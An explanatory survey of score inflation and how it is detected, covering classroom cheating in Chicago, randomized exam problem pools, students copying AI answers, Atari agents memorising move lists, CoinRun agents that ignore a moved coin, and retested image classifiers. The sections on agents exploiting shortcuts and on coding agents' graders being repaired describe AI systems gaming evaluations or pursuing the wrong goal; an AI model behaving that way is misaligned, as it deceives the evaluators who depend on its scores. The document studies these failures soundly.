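The retest changed both the questions and the supervision, so if a class's score collapses, someone may have changed the answer sheets, read out answers during the official test or taught the questions beforehand. Jacob and Levitt say they cannot tell these apart from the answers alone. An early version of their analysis, which the Reporter covered in *familiarity boosts cheating*, linked reusing an old test to 25% more cheating in reading and 10% more in mathematics. In *Rotten Apples*, they found no significant effect of reuse and concluded that drilling from old tests was not an important part of what they were detecting.

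Identifying who cheated is even harder. Except in third grade, teachers generally swapped classes for the test, so the children's own teacher was usually not in the room. The principal or a test coordinator kept the papers before the test, and the coordinator delivered the answer sheets to the district afterwards. In at least two schools, the retest pointed to organised cheating, probably by administrators.

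The district used the retest to decide where to investigate. It picked out 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a grade equivalent on average, examined their answer sheets for erasures and sent people to the schools. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that the district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. The district's chief attorney had earlier told the Reporter that proving cheating usually took an eyewitness, and she could remember only two incidents that had led to discipline. Jacob and Levitt wrote in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* that a preliminary look at the 2003 results suggested cheating had declined.

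A later Chicago case over a different test shows the danger of assuming that a teacher took part in cheating found in their class. According to the Illinois Appellate Court, a hearing officer found that a tenured teacher had taken no part in the cheating. The school board accepted this but still fired him for not reporting the irregularities and for leaving an earlier dismissal off his job application. The Illinois State Bar Association reports that he got his job back, with back pay. The CPS Office of Inspector General, the district's watchdog, has since recommended recording who supervises each test so that the district can analyse results by supervisor.

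If a class's score falls much more on the retest than the scores of comparable honest classes, that is strong evidence that its official score was false. The fall can't show which adult falsified the score or whether the class's teacher knew.

### Gains that did not reach the state test

A class that keeps its gains on a retest may still have an inflated score. The retest was another version of the Iowa test, so, like the parallel form in the 1991 study, it could not reveal coaching for the test's style. Jacob and Levitt call the teachers of classes with honest gains "good teachers", but they did not check whether those classes had improved on any other test. They also acknowledge that some of the classes may have looked good only because the children had done badly the year before.

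In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) found that Chicago's scores on the Iowa test rose sharply after 1996. By 2000 they were about 0.3 standard deviations above the level he had predicted in mathematics and 0.2 above it in reading. Other large Midwestern cities saw no such rise. Cheating, he wrote, could explain only an extremely small part of Chicago's rise. But he found no comparable jump on the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, a state test that carried no penalties for Chicago's schools or pupils. He concluded that the gains came mostly from skills specific to the Iowa test and from pupils trying harder.

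Jacob was more cautious in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Chicago's pupils had improved about as much on the state test as on the Iowa test over the 1990s, but their progress on the state test had mostly begun before the penalties came in and didn't speed up afterwards. The gains therefore look general over the whole decade, but inflated if one looks for a change in 1997. Some differences between the tests had nothing to do with inflation. The state test put more weight on problem-solving, and some of its reading questions had several right answers. Pupils may also have stopped trying on it once only the Iowa test counted. Jacob had no comparison group like the 17 honest classes to show how much of the difference came from content or effort, and he lacked the state test's question-by-question results, which might have helped.

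On the Iowa test, the share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Teachers had probably concentrated on the skills that counted most towards the Iowa score. Jacob doesn't think this makes the gains worthless, because a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something, even if her score overstates how much mathematics she knows.

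## University exams that give each student a different problem

Many large university courses have too many students to examine in one room, so they run asynchronous exams, in which each student books a time over several days. Students who go first can tell the others what was on the exam. To make these tips less useful, some courses use a computer to give different students different problems.

Chen, West and Zilles (2018), in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?*, studied how different the problems have to be. They used records from an introductory mechanical engineering course whose 425 students sat 13 exams in a supervised computer lab. Students could not take notes or photos out of the room, so anyone passing on a problem had to remember it.

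### Generators and pools

A problem generator is a program that writes problems from a template, with new numbers each time. For example, one might ask for the tension in a cable holding up a shop sign, with a different weight and angle for each student. A student couldn't use a friend's answer of 340 newtons, but could still practise the method after hearing that the exam had "the one with the shop sign".

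An exam consists of slots, and each slot has a pool of one or more generators. For each student, the computer picks a generator at random from the pool and uses it to write a problem. If the pool holds one generator, everybody gets the same problem with different numbers and a different answer. If it holds four, about a quarter of the class gets each of four different problems.

The mechanical engineering course used pools of one, two and four generators. Students could practise with these generators in the homework as often as they liked. Every student also got exam problems that had been kept secret.

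### Signs of a tip-off in the homework records

Chen and colleagues had no direct evidence that anyone had passed on a problem, so they looked at what each student practised after the first person started an exam and before she started it herself. A student who knew what was on the exam would probably spend far more of that time practising its problems than her classmates did.

For each exam, the researchers worked out *p*, the share of the class's practice attempts in these periods that went to problems on the exam. If a student made *n* attempts and chose problems the way the class did, the number that happened to be on the exam, *K*, would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. They classified her as a cheat if her actual number, *k*, was so high that

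P(K ≥ k) < 0.0001.

Suppose 30% of the class's practice attempts were on problems that appeared on the exam. If a student made 20 attempts, about 6 of them should be on exam problems. The chance of 14 or more is about 2.6 in 10,000, which is too high to make her a suspected cheat, but the chance of 15 or more is about 0.4 in 10,000, which is low enough. A student who made only two attempts, both on exam problems, would not be suspected, because that would happen by chance 9% of the time.

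This rule flagged 5.5% of students on an average exam and never more than 10%. If each attempt were independent of the last, chance alone would have produced about one false alarm per 10,000 students. But students often try the same problem several times in a row, so the rule probably flagged some honest ones. It also missed anyone who got a tip and didn't act on it in the homework system. The researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.05, and the advantage always shrank as the pools grew.

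### From 13 points to about 2

The averages in this table are calculated from the regression coefficients that Chen and colleagues published. The advantage is given in percentage points with its 95% interval.

| Exam problem | Average score: others, suspected cheats | Cheats' adjusted advantage | Share of these problems practised: others, suspected cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 79%, 78% | used as the baseline | could not practise |
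| Pool of one | 75%, 86% | 12.8 (9.1 to 16.5) | 40%, 83% |
| Pool of two | 89%, 89% | 2.1 (−5.1 to 9.4) | 52%, 74% |
| Pool of four | 80%, 79% | 1.5 (−5.7 to 8.8) | 40%, 57% |

The suspected cheats did slightly worse than the others on the secret problems, so the researchers adjusted for that with a difference-in-differences analysis. When only the numbers changed, the suspected cheats had an advantage of about 13 points. With pools of two or four, the advantage fell to about 2 points.

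The course had only eight slots with pools of two and eight with pools of four, so those estimates are imprecise. The interval for pools of four lies entirely below the interval for pools of one, which is good evidence that the cheats' advantage shrank. But the interval for pools of four extends up to 8.8 points, so a sizeable advantage may have survived. The evidence from pools of two is even weaker, because those problems happened to be easy. Honest students averaged 89% on them, which left the cheats little room to do better.

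### How much of the pool a cheat can prepare

Suppose a friend tells a student which problem he got in one slot, and practising that problem would raise her score on it by 16 points. With a pool of one problem, she gains all 16. With a pool of two, she has a one-in-two chance of getting the problem she practised, so she gains 8 points on average. With a pool of four, she gains an average of 4.

A student can learn more of the problems by asking more friends. With a pool of four problems, two friends will together have seen an average of 1 − (3/4)², or 44%, of the pool, and four friends will have seen 68%. But she then has several problems to practise for each slot on the exam.

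The homework records fit this explanation. The suspected cheats had practised 43 percentage points more of the problems than other students on pools of one, but only 17 points more on pools of four. If their advantage in marks had shrunk in proportion, it would have fallen from 12.8 points to about 5. The estimate was 1.5, but 5 is well within its margin of error, so the smaller share of problems practised could explain the whole drop. Cheats may also struggle to remember so many solutions, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

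These figures come from a single course, and the researchers inferred from students' behaviour which of them had cheated. The baseline is also uncertain, so the estimate of the cheats' advantage could be too low if the secret problems also leaked, or too high if the cheats neglected everything they had no tip about. The course made cheating unusually easy by putting the same problems in the homework, and the researchers expect pools of entirely secret problems to give cheats an even smaller advantage.

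They also suggest that an instructor with large enough pools could publish every generator in advance, because memorising them all would be harder than learning the course. They don't know how large the pools would need to be.

### Experiments with early and late sitters

In *Measuring the Score Advantage on Asynchronous Exams in an Undergraduate CS Course*, Silva, West and Zilles (2020) compared two exam schedules without having to guess who had cheated. They randomly split 321 computer science students into two groups. For each of four exams, one group took the exam together on Tuesday, while students in the other chose times between Wednesday and Saturday. The groups swapped schedules after each exam.

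Students who took the exam later scored 3.05 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 1.8 to 4.3). A few cheats could not account for this difference, because if 5.5% of a class gained 13 points on every problem, the class average would rise by only 0.7 points. Either tips reached many more people in this course, or students benefited from extra days to study and from choosing their own exam time.

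Some of the advantage probably came from tips, because it was about 4 points smaller on questions with randomised numbers than on questions that were the same for everyone. Extra study should have helped with both. The largest advantage, about 6 points, came on the exam with the fewest randomised questions. But the instructors did not choose at random which questions to vary. More than 90% of the slots also had a pool of one, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger pools.

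*Cheating in an Online Academic Exam* (Klijn, Mdaghri Alaoui and Vorsatz, 2024) describes an unsupervised online game theory exam taken by 463 students in Spain. Everyone started at about the same time, but a randomly chosen half of the class got each problem one stage earlier than the other half. Students could not go back to earlier problems. Each problem had two, four or six versions, which differed mainly in their numbers.

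The students who met a problem later finished it 19.5% faster on average but scored no higher. *Academic integrity in on-line exams* (2022), by the same researchers, reports on an earlier exam with only one version of each problem. In that exam, students in the later stage were 18.1% faster and gave 7.7% more correct answers. The researchers conclude that students in the newer exam still cheated, but saved time without gaining marks. In the published version, *Online academic exams* (2024), Vorsatz and Klijn say that as few as two versions of a problem can make cheating less effective.

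That conclusion relies on comparing two different exams, because every problem in the newer one had at least two versions. Using six versions instead of two made no detectable difference. Students may also speed up late in an exam because they are tired or short of time. On one of the last two problems, the share of questions left blank rose from 10% to 26% when students met it in the final stage. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the first two problems, where later students were also 18% to 19% faster but typically still had more than an hour left.

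New numbers removed the advantage in marks in Spain but left 13 points of it in the Illinois engineering course, probably because the students had different amounts of time to share help. The Spanish students had only minutes, which is enough to send an answer but hardly enough to teach a method, while the engineering students had days and a homework system to practise on. Examiners deciding how deeply to alter the problems should therefore consider how long students have to pass on tips.

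### The luck of the draw

Question pools can be unfair to honest students, because one may draw a harder question than another. Changing the numbers in a question carries less of this risk. *Are We Fair?* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which only 2 of 57 automatically generated items varied in difficulty. Even so, the average score on one problem in the Spanish exam ranged from 2.3 to 3.8 points out of 5, depending on the version.

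Sud, West and Zilles (2019), in *Reducing Difficulty Variance in Randomized Assessments*, proposed discarding generated exams that are unusually easy or hard. They call a set of exams fair to a student if her expected score is the same on all of them. She can't sit thousands of exams, so they estimate this from the scores of past students, whom they divide into five groups by ability because a question with an ordinary average score can still be very hard for the weakest group.

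The computer generates thousands of exams and predicts each group's score on each one. It keeps exam *e* only if, for every group *g*,

|s(e, g) − μ(g)| ≤ c × σ(g),

where *s* is the group's predicted score on that exam, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its predicted scores across all the exams. The instructor chooses *c*. A smaller value makes the exams more equal, but if she makes it too small, the same few questions will keep coming up and students can predict them again.

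Sud and colleagues measured that danger with entropy, the average surprise in a random draw:

H = −Σ P(q) log₂ P(q),

where P(q) is the probability of drawing question *q*. Four equally likely questions have an entropy of 2 bits. If discarding exams left one of them with a probability of 70% and the others with 10% each, the entropy would fall to about 1.36 bits. In a trial on a made-up five-question exam, using real students' scores, setting *c* to 0.4 cut the spread in difficulty by more than half with almost no loss of entropy. Below 0.4, entropy fell quickly. The weakest students had faced the widest spread in difficulty, and they benefited most.

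Fowler and colleagues estimated how much a student's exam score depends on which version she gets. They simulated students in two real computing courses taking 100 randomly drawn versions of each exam, 500 times per version. Most of the variation in a student's scores came from chance in her own performance. Differences between versions changed her score by about 5 percentage points at worst, but that figure is an average over the 100 versions, so an unlucky draw could lower her score by more.

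Emeka and Zilles (2020), in *Student Perceptions of Fairness and Security in Versioned Programming Exams*, found that students who worried about unfairness tended to be doing badly in the course, but were no more likely than other students to have had a harder version of the latest exam.

Another option is to adjust the marks. In *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*, Chen, Hartline and Zoeter point out that averaging a student's marks is fair before the draw, when everyone has the same chances, but not after some students have drawn harder questions. They propose estimating the grade each student would have got on the whole question bank.

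Professional testing organisations can build this balance into the exam through linear-on-the-fly testing. A computer assembles a separate test for each candidate from a large pool of items, so the organisation doesn't print two or eight fixed forms. Every test has to meet the same requirements for content and difficulty. The questions don't get harder or easier in response to the candidate's answers, as they do in an adaptive test.

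Organisations usually match the difficulty of the tests using item response theory, a statistical model that relates a candidate's ability to their chance of getting each question right. The model can also score tests of unequal difficulty. Sud and colleagues think university students would never accept being marked this way, because the value of a question would depend on which others the student had answered correctly.

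Large pools also take a lot of work to write. Two 30-question tests drawn from a pool of 300 share an average of 30²/300, or 3, questions. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimized collusion prevention for online exams during social distancing*, consider a pool that size too large to update often. They used 60 questions for a 40-question online exam and controlled the order instead. Students answered one question at a time and couldn't go back. The researchers scheduled the questions so that weaker students mostly saw each one before stronger students did. By the time a strong student could share an answer, it was usually too late for a weak one to use it. The researchers calculated with a model of how students collude that copying would raise the average score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, compared with 19 points if everyone got the same questions at the same time.

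### When students can ask a language model

A pool of problems protects an exam because students don't know which one they will get. This helps little if students can use a language model during the exam, since the model can attempt a problem that nobody has leaked. Pools should still work in a supervised lab with a restricted network. In an unsupervised online exam, they may stop students from copying one another but not from copying a model's answer.

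Direct evidence on this is scarce. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) reports that it is unknown how much students use specialised AI cheating tools. Language models may make problem pools easier to fill, and *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026) describes using them to write physics problems that share a structure. But having more problems won't deter students who can get any of them solved for them.

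*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes a way to catch students who copy answers from AI assistants. Researchers change the images in multiple-choice questions so that particular assistants give a recognisable pattern of answers, then look for that pattern in students' work. Checking a 20-question assignment can take 600 trial calls to each assistant. The method works only on assistants the researchers have tested, and only if a student copies blindly from one of them throughout. Printing a question and photographing it again may also weaken the effect.

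*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes changing the format to a spoken exam that students take at home. A language model makes up the questions during the exam, so there is no question bank to leak. Somebody off camera could still whisper answers, and the researchers claim only to have made cheating harder. They are not worried about students who work out the examiner's instructions and rehearse for every possible follow-up question, because a student who can answer them all has learned the material.

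## Video games changed so that memorised play fails

Researchers who train a program to play video games control everything it experiences, whereas university examiners have little control over what students learn before an exam. The researchers can therefore change the game while the program is still learning.

These programs, called agents, usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try moves and receive rewards, such as points in a game. Over millions of moves, they become more likely to make the ones that led to high rewards.

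Many researchers train and test agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The console had no source of random numbers, so nearly every game starts in the same state and the same moves always have the same results. A program that finds a good list of moves can replay it for the same score every time, without looking at the screen.

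### The Brute and sticky actions

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of this kind, called the Brute. It stores every sequence of moves it has tried, along with the results. It mostly replays the best sequence so far, but occasionally makes a random move in case that leads to a higher score. In a predictable game, the same sequence always gets the same score, so the Brute has to try it only once. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

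Some evaluators had tried to prevent memorisation by starting each game with a random number of idle moves. The idle moves make no difference in some games, such as Freeway, and play is as predictable as before once they are over. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that a limit of 30 idle moves allows only 30 different starts, so an agent can still memorise what to do after each one. Machado and colleagues say that programs like the Brute still perform well under this rule.

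They proposed sticky actions instead. At every time step, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new move and repeats the previous one. This makes no difference if the two moves are the same, so it affects a memorised list only where the move changes. A run with 20 changes of move survives intact with probability

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. With 100 changes, the probability is about 3 in 10 trillion. One late move doesn't always ruin a game, so these are the chances of an exact replay and not of a good score.

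Sticky actions should do little harm to an agent that responds to the screen. A change of move takes effect a third of a time step late on average (0.25/0.75), and the agent can correct for whatever happened in between. Substituting random moves would also defeat a memorised list of moves, but it could ruin the play of an agent that responds to the screen. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong hop can throw the player off a pyramid and lose a life.

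Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning agents, DQN and Sarsa, on five games, with and without sticky actions. DQN uses a neural network to learn directly from the screen, while the Sarsa agent uses hand-designed features. The table shows average scores over the last 100 games played in training.

| Game | The Brute: predictable → sticky | Sarsa: predictable → sticky | DQN: predictable → sticky |
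|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute had led on Asterix and Space Invaders, but with sticky actions it came last on every game. Judging by the scores of the two learning agents, the change made the games only slightly harder. On Asterix, DQN kept 89% of its score and the Sarsa agent 82%, while the Brute kept 4%.

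*Dopamine* (2018), which presents software for such experiments, also found that sticky actions usually lower the scores of learning agents somewhat but leave the better agent ahead. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human benchmark with sticky actions on.

### Agents that memorise the maze

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed that sticky actions can miss a different kind of memorisation. Their agents moved around small mazes, collecting objects that raised their score and avoiding objects that reduced it. The highest possible score was 2.1. The researchers trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes, then tested them on new ones.

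They also made a version that agents could master only by memorising the mazes. For each object in each training maze, they decided at random whether to reverse its value, and kept that choice whenever the maze came up again. An object worth collecting in one maze might lose the agent points in the next, so nothing an agent learned about objects in one maze would help in another. The table gives average scores for the three best agents of each kind.

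| Training mazes | Ordinary values: training mazes, new mazes | Random values: training mazes, new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1, −0.1 | 2.1, −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1, 1.2 | 2.1, −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1, 2.0 | 2.0, −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1, 2.1 | 1.2, −0.1 |

With ordinary values, all the agents scored perfectly on their training mazes, but some did just as well on new mazes and others did very badly. With random values, agents memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly.

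Zhang and colleagues then retested agents in their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored well. Even with stickier actions, the test barely distinguished agents trained on 10 mazes from those trained on 10,000. Using sticky actions and random starts during training improved scores on new mazes a little, but the agents could still memorise mazes with random values.

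The Brute fails under sticky actions because it replays a memorised list of moves, which works only if the whole game goes as it did before. An agent that has memorised a maze instead chooses each move from what is on the screen. Sticky actions don't change the maze, so if a repeated move carries the agent past a turning, the screen still shows the maze it memorised and the agent can go back.

### Levels that the agent has never seen

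The alternative is to change the levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, a technique designers call procedural generation, and it can produce about four billion levels.

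The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, of which it met about 2 million. All agents trained for the same number of time steps. The researchers then tested them on unseen levels and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They used two neural networks, one deeper than the other. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed.

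| Training levels | Simpler network: training levels, unseen levels | Deeper network: training levels, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5, 66.8 | 99.4, 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9, 70.5 | 99.2, 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7, 72.5 | 97.7, 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2, 78.4 | 97.7, 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2, 87.6 | 98.0, 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9, 90.0 | 98.1, 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed almost all of those levels but only two-thirds of unseen ones. With 4,000 levels, the gap was under 2 percentage points for the deeper network and still 12 points for the simpler one.

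This gap is easier to interpret than most of those in earlier sections because the same generator makes the training levels and the unseen ones, so neither set is harder on average. The gap therefore directly estimates inflation. The unlimited agents had no fixed set of levels to memorise, and their gaps were less than 1 point, which supports this interpretation.

The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues found a gap of 24 points after training on 1,000 mazes, 12 points after 16,000, and no gap after 128,000.

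In CoinRun, researchers sometimes replaced the agent's move with a random one during training on 500 levels. This improved its score on unseen levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting they tried, but they had also doubled the training time. The result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because noise can make an agent somewhat better at new levels without showing an evaluator which agents have memorised the old ones.

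*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as the ones they had trained on. That takes a lot of computing, so the researchers recommended training on 500 levels for routine tests, or 200 on the easy setting.

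The researchers also imitated how agents train on Atari games. An agent always started on the same first level and moved to the next in a fixed order when it succeeded. In most games, it became good at the first several levels, which gave what they call "an illusion of meaningful progress". When they put the levels in random order, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

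### The moved coin

CoinRun's generator varies the platforms and obstacles but always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that looks for the coin would therefore get the same score as one that simply runs to the right, even on levels neither has seen.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

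Added difficulty can't explain this, because the agents could reach the end of the altered levels and often went straight past the coin on the way. Their behaviour is better evidence than their scores, because running to the right often takes an agent through the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, so most of the successes were probably accidents. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for coins.

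The agents might also have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward predicted the most reward just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The two parts of the agent had learned different shortcuts that didn't depend on the coin.

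It is debatable whether the agents made a mistake, because nothing in their training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training, so one is wrong only because the researchers intended the other.

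### How much variation is enough

Varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. If running to the right collected about 55% of those coins, as it did in the follow-up, the shortcut failed in fewer than 1 in 100 training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

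Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. These agents went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents continued to rely on the location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was an unreliable guide by then.

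Variation during training removes a shortcut only if it makes the shortcut fail. The same applies when developers repair coding agents' graders during training. An unlimited supply of CoinRun levels prevents agents from memorising levels, but it doesn't discourage them from running to the right, because that works on every level. Agents that learn to do this have overfitted to the generator. Held-out levels from the same generator can't reveal the problem, so evaluators also need tests that break the generator's patterns. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Justesen and others in which an agent's success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made its training levels.

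### Simplified Atari games

Sticky actions have since become common in Atari research, but agents that train with them still rely on shortcuts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed Atari games by altering the console's memory during play. Most of their changes should make the games easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

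In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. Earlier work had found that agents do this, so Blüml and colleagues included a version in which the computer's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. Sticky actions would not expose this shortcut, because the paddle would still follow the ball.

To check that the changes did not make the games harder, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the original and 15 on an altered version. People did better on 13 of the 15 altered games, slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, one of the strongest agents in the study, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 altered games, and the other standard agents lost even more.

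The researchers chose those 15 versions because they expected people to do well on them and most agents did badly, so the results don't show how often agents fail on easier games. In a broader comparison of about 30 altered versions of 17 games, every type of agent lost points, but IMPALA still scored above the expert human benchmark on average.

The human players are also an imperfect comparison. They could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents had finished learning. They also know from everyday life that a parked car is less dangerous than a moving one. An agent may score lower simply because stopped cars are unfamiliar, in which case the lower score wouldn't identify any particular shortcut. Blüml and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence that agents choose the right moves for the wrong reasons. That conclusion is most convincing for games like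 Pong, where they removed a specific clue that agents were known to use.

Agents that first identify the objects on the screen did better. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one type lost only about 20% of its score across the broader set. But even these agents scored much lower when the researchers changed how some of the games worked.

### Comparing agents with random play

Procgen is also still in use. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses some of its games to test whether agents can handle unseen levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a method that trains on 200 levels of each game and beats Procgen's original baseline on most games. Chaser, Heist and Maze remain difficult.

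A small gap between an agent's scores on training levels and unseen levels can be misleading, because an agent that has learned nothing does equally badly on both. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) therefore compared trained agents with random play on eight Procgen games. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem, random play scored 3.15 on unseen levels and trained agents scored 2.88, with no detectable difference. Longer training raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice what random play scored there, but did not improve the score on unseen levels, so the extra learning apparently applied only to the training levels.

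Keshari also found that the way an agent's moves are chosen during testing can reverse the result. A trained agent assigns a probability to each possible move, and an evaluator can either draw moves at random according to those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, a digging game, the same agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when their moves were drawn by probability and 0.60 when they always took the most likely move. Random play scored 1.17. Always taking the most likely move may have trapped the agents in a failing routine that an occasional different move would have broken, though Keshari did not establish the cause. In FruitBot, however, agents did better with the most likely move.

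Of the 12 sets of published Procgen code that Keshari examined, 11 test agents on unseen levels. All 11 draw moves at random for agents of this type, but in nine the testing code doesn't set this explicitly. Keshari's experiments were small. Most of the agents had less than a third of the training that Procgen's designers recommend for the easy setting, so the low scores don't show how well the best current agents can do.

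Researchers now generate much more than game levels. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists simulated physics and three-dimensional worlds among the environments that programs can generate, and itself generates machine-learning research tasks. More variety leaves an agent fewer regularities to exploit, but developers can still train agents on any fixed set of variations. Blüml and colleagues warn that this could happen to their altered Atari games. They think that an agent trained only on the original game that could also handle every altered version would probably have learned the intended task, but that inference fails once developers train agents on the altered versions too.

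## New test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

People have to find and label new photographs, which takes much longer than generating a new game level with a program. Researchers who build image classifiers (programs that name what a picture shows) have therefore reused the same test pictures for years. Two of their most popular sets are CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and thrones.

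ImageNet and CIFAR-10 each have separate training images, so classifiers don't learn from the test images directly. But researchers try many versions of a classifier and publish the one that does best on the test, and others then build on that version. After almost ten years and thousands of papers, this repeated selection might have overfitted the field's classifiers to the test images.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to infer hidden answers from scores alone. Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant submits 400 sheets of random guesses. About half will score above 50% by luck. She keeps those and answers each question the way most of them did. Each sheet she kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages, so her new sheet should score about 57%. It would score about 50% on any other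 questions. Researchers who pick the best of many classifiers can benefit from luck in the same way, even if they aren't trying to cheat.

### Following the original recipes

To find out whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets using the original methods (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

The images in CIFAR-10 came from a larger collection called Tiny Images, which has much more detailed labels. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) explains that these labels let the researchers match the original mix of subjects within each category. Two of the researchers labelled the new images, a job that paid students had done for the original set. The new set contained 2,000 images.

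For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs that people had uploaded to the website Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that belonged to a given category. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it, and pictures with a high selection frequency are usually clear examples of their category. The grids also included some original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies. They then chose ten new photographs per category with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals.

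| Test | Classifier | Original images | New images | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the original test | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, a widely used neural network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
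| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every classifier did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% when an answer counted as right if the correct category was among its five best guesses. That drop is equivalent to about five years of progress.

### Why the ranking counts against overfitting

Chance can account for only about 1 point of these drops, because the new test sets are large. The rest must come from inflated scores on the original tests or a difference in difficulty between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues had no group of classifiers known to be unaffected by test reuse, which they would have needed to separate the two, since any of the classifiers could have benefited from it.

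They compared older and newer classifiers instead. The newer ones are the product of more rounds of selection on the same images, so if selection had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most on new images. In fact, they tended to lose less. The order of the classifiers also barely changed, and straight lines fit the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

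A 10-point lead on the old ImageNet test therefore became a lead of about 11 points on the new one. If the lead had come from luck with particular images, it should have shrunk.

The steep slope for CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks. Good classifiers bunch together near 100% on an easy test, and a harder test spreads them out. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this, in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is

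Φ(skill − difficulty),

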